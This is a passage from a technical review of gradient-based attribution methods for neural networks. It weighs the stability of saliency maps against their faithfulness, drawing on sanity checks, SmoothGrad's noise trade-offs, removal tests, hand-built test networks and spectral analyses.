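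Noisy copies take little work to set up because they need only one trained network. Dropout needs no further preparation if the network already contains dropout layers, while the Laplace approximation needs an estimate of the curvature. An ensemble of ten networks requires ten training runs and ten times the storage. Explaining an input then takes ten gradient calculations, compared with 50 for NoiseGrad with 50 copies or 100 for the posterior maps described above. The extra training is usually practical for small tabular models. For a large network, Woerl and colleagues suggest last-layer Grad-CAM as the least affected alternative, though they warn that the remaining variation could still matter in critical uses.

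## Whether a stable attribution is a faithful one

An attribution map that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly stable under any change to the weights, but it contains no information about the network. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that minimizing an explanation's sensitivity alone can produce a constant, trivial explanation. Stability is therefore useful only if the map also depends on what the network has learned.

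### Destroying the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this dependence. The first replaces trained weights with random ones, either progressively from the output layer to the input or in one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it has memorized more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

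They tried several attribution methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through ReLU units, hardly changed no matter how many layers they randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. Such maps can still look convincing because viewers often expect to see an object's outline.

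For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and a bird in one picture remained recognizable. Multiplying by the input values probably preserves part of the map, as in the similar test by Lin and colleagues.

In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues concluded that the weight test is unsuitable for ranking attribution methods. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would pass it, and they showed that uninformative maps can score well. They also found that channels with large activations tend to keep contributing strongly to the output when the layers above them are randomized, so even a faithful map may change only partly.

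It is reasonable to require that a map change little under small weight noise and a lot when randomization destroys the learned weights. The first condition has an exception. Moving the parameters of $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ along the flat direction of the loss preserves the fit to the training example but changes the slope, so a faithful gradient attribution has to change too. Instability therefore counts against an attribution method only if the property the method measures has stayed the same.

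A method can meet both halves of the requirement and still be unfaithful. Suppose a method computes the plain gradient and then flips the map upside down. Flipping two maps doesn't change the cosine similarity between them, so the method does exactly as well as the plain gradient in both tests, even though it assigns the scores for the top of the image to the bottom.

### Which model an averaged map explains

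As shown earlier, averaging signed gradients over noisy copies of a network gives the gradient of their average output. As an estimate of the gradient of the one network in use, the result is biased. Write $g$ for that network's gradient, $\bar g$ for the expected gradient of a noisy copy, and $v$ for the total variance between copies. The average of $K$ copies then has an expected squared error of

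$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_K - g\|^2 = \|\bar g - g\|^2 + \frac{v}{K}$$

More copies reduce only the second term. For example, the threshold unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - b)$ with $b = 1$ has a gradient of 1 at $x = 1.01$, but with noise of 0.2 in $b$ the expected gradient is 0.52. The squared error is 0.48 with one copy and 0.23 with 100, and it never falls below 0.23.

Averaging over separately trained networks can introduce a similar bias. Suppose two features are always equal in a lender's data, and half of the networks it could have trained compute $5x_1$ while the other half compute $5x_2$. The average attribution is $(2.5, 2.5)$, and any two large ensembles will give this same result. If the lender uses a network that computes $5x_1$, an applicant who improves only the second feature gains nothing.

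One defence of averaging is that the map is not always meant to describe a single network. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, distinguish between debugging a network and using networks to discover something about the world. An engineer who wants to know why a network misclassified a picture needs a map that shows that network's peculiarities. A researcher looking for signs of anaemia in retinal photographs wants an answer that doesn't depend on which network happened to be trained, so the average over training runs is a reasonable target. In the lender's case, the average correctly indicates that the data cannot separate the two features. But the average still describes what one architecture and training procedure tend to learn, so a shortcut that every network learns will still appear in it.

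The other defence is to deploy the ensemble itself. If the system's output is the average of its members' scores, the average of their gradients is its exact gradient and the bias disappears. But the averaged attribution must use the same output as the system. An ensemble that averages probabilities needs the average of the probability gradients, which gives less weight to very confident members. If the members vote, as in the selective ensembles discussed earlier, the averaged gradient describes their mean score rather than the vote. For a NoiseGrad map made from 50 copies, this defence would also mean running all 50 for every prediction.

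### Gaussian smoothing and the training data

Ye and Farnia studied how SmoothGrad affects a map's dependence on the training data. They define the stability error as the largest expected difference that replacing one of the $n$ training examples makes to a map's distance from the average map over all training sets. They assume training by SGD for $T$ steps, with a learning rate of at most $c/t$ at step $t$, and a loss whose curvature with respect to the weights never exceeds $\beta$.

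For plain gradients, their upper bound on the stability error is proportional to

$$\frac{T^{\beta c/(\beta c + 1)}}{n - 1}$$

when the other quantities are fixed. SmoothGrad with input noise $\sigma$ multiplies the bound by

$$\left(\frac{A}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c + 1)}$$

where $A$ depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. The paper's introduction describes this as an improvement by a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the exponent makes it weaker. Doubling $\sigma$ lowers the bound by 29% if $\beta c = 1$ and by only 7% if $\beta c = 9$. Since $\beta$ limits the curvature at every setting of the weights, the theorem is not about flat minima.

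The bound and the map both shrink to zero as $\sigma$ grows. If a function's values lie between $-B$ and $B$, the gradient of its smoothed version has length at most about $0.8B/\sigma$. With enough noise, two maps are close because both are nearly zero, which is the trivial explanation again.

Ye and Farnia call the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps the fidelity error. They bound it by a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of input features. An upper bound that grows with $\sigma$ doesn't prove that the error grows. A bound of this form also requires smooth activation functions, because just above a ReLU unit's threshold, even tiny noise can lower the average gradient from 1 to about 0.5.

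The experiments are more direct evidence. Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images. As $\sigma$ increased, the two networks' maps became more similar to each other and less similar to their own unsmoothed versions. The next table shows the ImageNet results for noise equal to 15% of the pixel range, averaged over 100 noisy inputs. Overlap is the number of pixels in both top-500 lists divided by the number in at least one.

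| Networks compared | Attribution | SSIM, unsmoothed | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, unsmoothed | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, different training data | Plain gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet50, different training data | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| ResNet50, different training data | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
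| ResNet50, different training recipes | Plain gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin Transformer | Plain gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

Scaling down a map's values does not change which pixels are in its top 500, so smaller gradients alone can't explain the gain in overlap. Agreement is still low, since an overlap of 0.122 means the two networks share only about 109 of their top 500 pixels, up from about 57 without smoothing.

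Fidelity in this sense differs from faithfulness. The plain gradient has zero fidelity error by definition, even where the output is level and the gradient misses an important feature. Tan and Tian (2023) proved in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that SmoothGrad also trades off faithfulness against robustness to input changes.

### The trade-off as the noise grows

A small example shows how the trade-off depends on $\sigma$. Suppose the gradients of two networks each consist of the slow wave $\cos(x)$ plus a ripple with the same height and ten times the frequency. The two ripples are a quarter of a cycle apart, so they are uncorrelated. Averaging over input noise multiplies the slow wave by $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$ and the ripples by $e^{-50\sigma^2}$. The table gives correlations over all inputs.

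| $\sigma$ | Between the two networks | With the network's own plain gradient | With the shared wave | Size relative to the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Adding a little noise is worthwhile here, because raising the noise level from 0 to 0.1 increases the agreement between networks by 0.23 and lowers fidelity by only 0.03. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 increases agreement by a similar amount but lowers fidelity by 0.17. Beyond 0.3, more noise brings no further improvement in agreement.

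The best $\sigma$ depends on what the map is supposed to describe. It is zero for the network's own gradient and about 0.3 for the pattern that both networks share. The example also assumes that the shared pattern is the slow one. If the networks shared a fine texture and differed in their slow waves, smoothing would remove the shared texture and keep the difference.

### How removal tests can favour smooth maps

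Most faithfulness scores come from removing or altering features and comparing the effect with the attribution. Pixel-flipping, or deletion, removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the output falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds them back. Bykov and colleagues also used a removal test to score the faithfulness of NoiseGrad.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the attribution to predict the effect of a random change $I$ in the input. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

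$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

On MNIST, increasing SmoothGrad's noise from 0.1 to 2.0 steadily made the maps less sensitive to input changes, while infidelity first fell and then rose. Moderate smoothing therefore improved both scores, whereas Ye and Farnia's fidelity error can only increase when smoothing starts.

The threshold unit at $x = 1.01$ helps explain the difference. Raising $x$ by 0.2 raises the output by 0.2, but lowering it by 0.2 lowers the output by only 0.01. The plain gradient of 1 predicts a change of 0.2 both ways, and the smoothed gradient of 0.52 predicts about 0.1. Their infidelities are 0.018 and 0.009 respectively. For changes of 0.005, only the plain gradient is exactly right. Removal tests usually make large changes, so smoothed gradients can score better on them even though the plain gradient correctly describes the network's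 response to small changes.

Smooth maps may also have an advantage because their top pixels are clustered in solid patches. Deleting a patch of 500 pixels can remove an object's head, while deleting 500 scattered pixels often leaves enough of the object for a network to recognize it, especially if the test fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels. Deleting a smooth map's top pixels can therefore lower the output more, even if the map is no better a guide to which individual pixels matter.

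### Networks built by hand

Another approach is to use a task for which the relevant features are known. Designing the data is not enough, because a network may solve the task in an unintended way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, describe a network that reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge of each picture, although the objects in the centre were also meant to matter.

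They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, detects specified colours and counts the pixels of each to find the most common one. Every pixel in the coloured patches has an equal effect on the counts, so the correct attribution is known. In a second version, any unspecified colour activates extra channels with random connections, which imitates a trained network's unpredictable response to unfamiliar inputs.

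Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by three removal tests and compared each ranking with the ranking based on the known answer. Sensitivity-N compares the attribution of a set of pixels with the effect of removing that set. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Removal test | Predictable network | Network with random responses to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
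| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the random responses, the ranking by insertion was almost unrelated to the correct ranking. Even on the predictable network, insertion and deletion were only moderately reliable.

Comparing attributions with the known answer also revealed poor settings. Integrated Gradients passed the faithfulness test with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), as its baseline but failed with black, although the two colours are hard to tell apart by eye. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

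These results don't settle whether smoothing is faithful in general. The relevant pixels form solid patches, which suits coarse maps. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the correct answer before comparing it with Grad-CAM and two other coarse methods. A trained network that relied on scattered pixels could give the opposite result. Hand-built networks are most useful for showing that a method can fail, which is how Zhang and colleagues use them.

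### What the noise level selects

A wave that repeats quickly has a steep slope even if it is low, so the gradient exaggerates fast variation in the output. Noise averages fast variation away. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, show that the two effects together act as a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies. A component $a\sin(kx)$ of the output contributes to the averaged gradient in proportion to

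$$a\,k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$$

For a fixed height $a$, this is largest at $k = 1/\sigma$, so doubling the noise halves the frequency that the map emphasizes.

Changing $\sigma$ can therefore reverse the ranking of features. For $f(x) = \sin(x_1) + 0.2\sin(10x_2)$ at $x = (0, 0)$, the plain gradient is $(1, 2)$, which ranks the second feature higher. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the average gradient is $(0.98, 0.27)$, which ranks the first higher. Both rankings are correct, but they apply to different scales of change in the input.

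Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove a similar reversal for averages of squared gradients, but their filter does not apply to squares in general. The average of $\cos^2(kx)$ over wide noise is ½ rather than zero, so averaging the squares can preserve the contribution of fast oscillations that signed averaging removes.

Signed averages also fail when the noise and the response are both symmetric, because positive and negative gradients cancel. Each colour detector in *AttributionLab* has a narrow peak at its target colour and falls equally on both sides, so its gradient at the peak, averaged over symmetric noise, is exactly zero for every $\sigma$. The attribution is perfectly stable, but it assigns nothing to the pixel that activates the detector.

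### Smoother explanations and smoother models

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, compared smoothing a map with smoothing the network. An explanation implicitly describes a smoothed model, and they define the explanation gap as the squared difference between that model's gradients and the original network's, summed over inputs. The smoothed model is usually inaccessible, so they estimate the gap from the change in a map's expected frequency, which measures how much fine detail the map contains.

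The next table gives their results for two versions of a convolutional network on Imagenette, one that uses ReLU and one that uses a smooth activation function throughout training. All values are multiplied by 10,000.

| Attribution | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: estimated gap | Smooth activation: expected frequency | Smooth activation: estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
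| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The plain gradient of the network trained with the smooth activation was simpler than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and it had no gap. However, the smooth network is a different model, and its gradient describes the ReLU network's behaviour no more accurately than SmoothGrad's map does.

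The estimated gap is also a weak test of faithfulness. It does not depend on where in the picture the detail lies, so the upside-down gradient map would have a gap of zero.

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, apply a different kind of spectral analysis to the attributions of all the classes at once. They put each class's attribution in a column of a matrix and scale the column to add up to 1. The matrix's singular values, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, describe how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. A small $s_1$ limits the noise in the map, which they call stability, while the overall size of the singular values reflects how much the maps can differ between classes, which they call sensitivity. Their combined score is

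$$\frac{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots}}{s_1}$$

With two pixels and two classes, a uniform map for both classes has singular values 1 and 0 and gets the lowest possible score, 1. Maess and colleagues use this map to argue that stability alone does not make an explanation good. If each class's attribution is entirely on its own pixel, the singular values are 1 and 1 and the score is 1.41. Swapping the two pixels also gives 1.41, even though each class then gets the other's explanation, so a high score does not establish faithfulness either.

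They found no single best amount of smoothing. For SmoothGrad on 100 ImageNet pictures, the best noise level was 0.32 by the combined score, 0.1 by pixel-flipping, and 0.03 by entropy, which measures how widely a map's scores are spread. They tried only four noise levels, but that alone can't explain a tenfold difference.

### Flat minima and faithfulness

The claim that flat minima give more faithful attributions can mean that training toward flat minima produces a model that is easier to explain, or that it makes the explanation of a given model more accurate. Only the first meaning fits an experiment that trains a new network. For a fixed network, the plain gradient is already the exact local derivative, however flat the minimum is.

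Flat training could still make that derivative more useful. The gradient $g$ predicts that an input change $\delta$ alters the output by $g \cdot \delta$, and for a smooth function the error is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \nabla_x^2 f\, \delta$$

If input gradients changed more slowly with the input in networks at flat minima, they would predict the effects of larger input changes more accurately and do better in removal tests. However, Ma and Ying's bound limits only the length of the input gradient, so it doesn't establish that the gradient changes slowly.

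The closest evidence comes from adversarial training, which makes a network's response flatter with respect to its input rather than its weights. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* reports that every explanation tested had lower infidelity on an adversarially trained MNIST network than on an ordinary one. Some of the improvement may reflect scale, because adversarial training makes outputs respond less to small changes, and multiplying a network's output by 0.1 multiplies the infidelity of its gradient by 0.01 without making the explanation any better. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports that adding its smoothing layer to adversarial training did not reduce faithfulness on ROAD, another removal test. Neither experiment was designed to isolate the effect of flatness in the weights.

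Mehrpanah and colleagues included SAM and high learning rates in their Imagenette comparison, but they measured accuracy and robustness to input changes, not faithfulness. Steadier maps in those networks could mean better explanations, simpler models, or both.

Flatter minima do not always give more faithful attributions when flatness is measured by the raw Hessian trace, because rescaling a network's layers changes the trace but not the gradient attributions. They might still tend to do so under ordinary training. Testing this would require networks of similar accuracy that differ in a rescaling-invariant measure of flatness. Researchers could then score the same attribution method on each network, dividing its infidelity by the variance of the output changes. Measuring the curvature of the output with respect to the input would also help show whether any gain in faithfulness came from the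 flatter networks being closer to linear.
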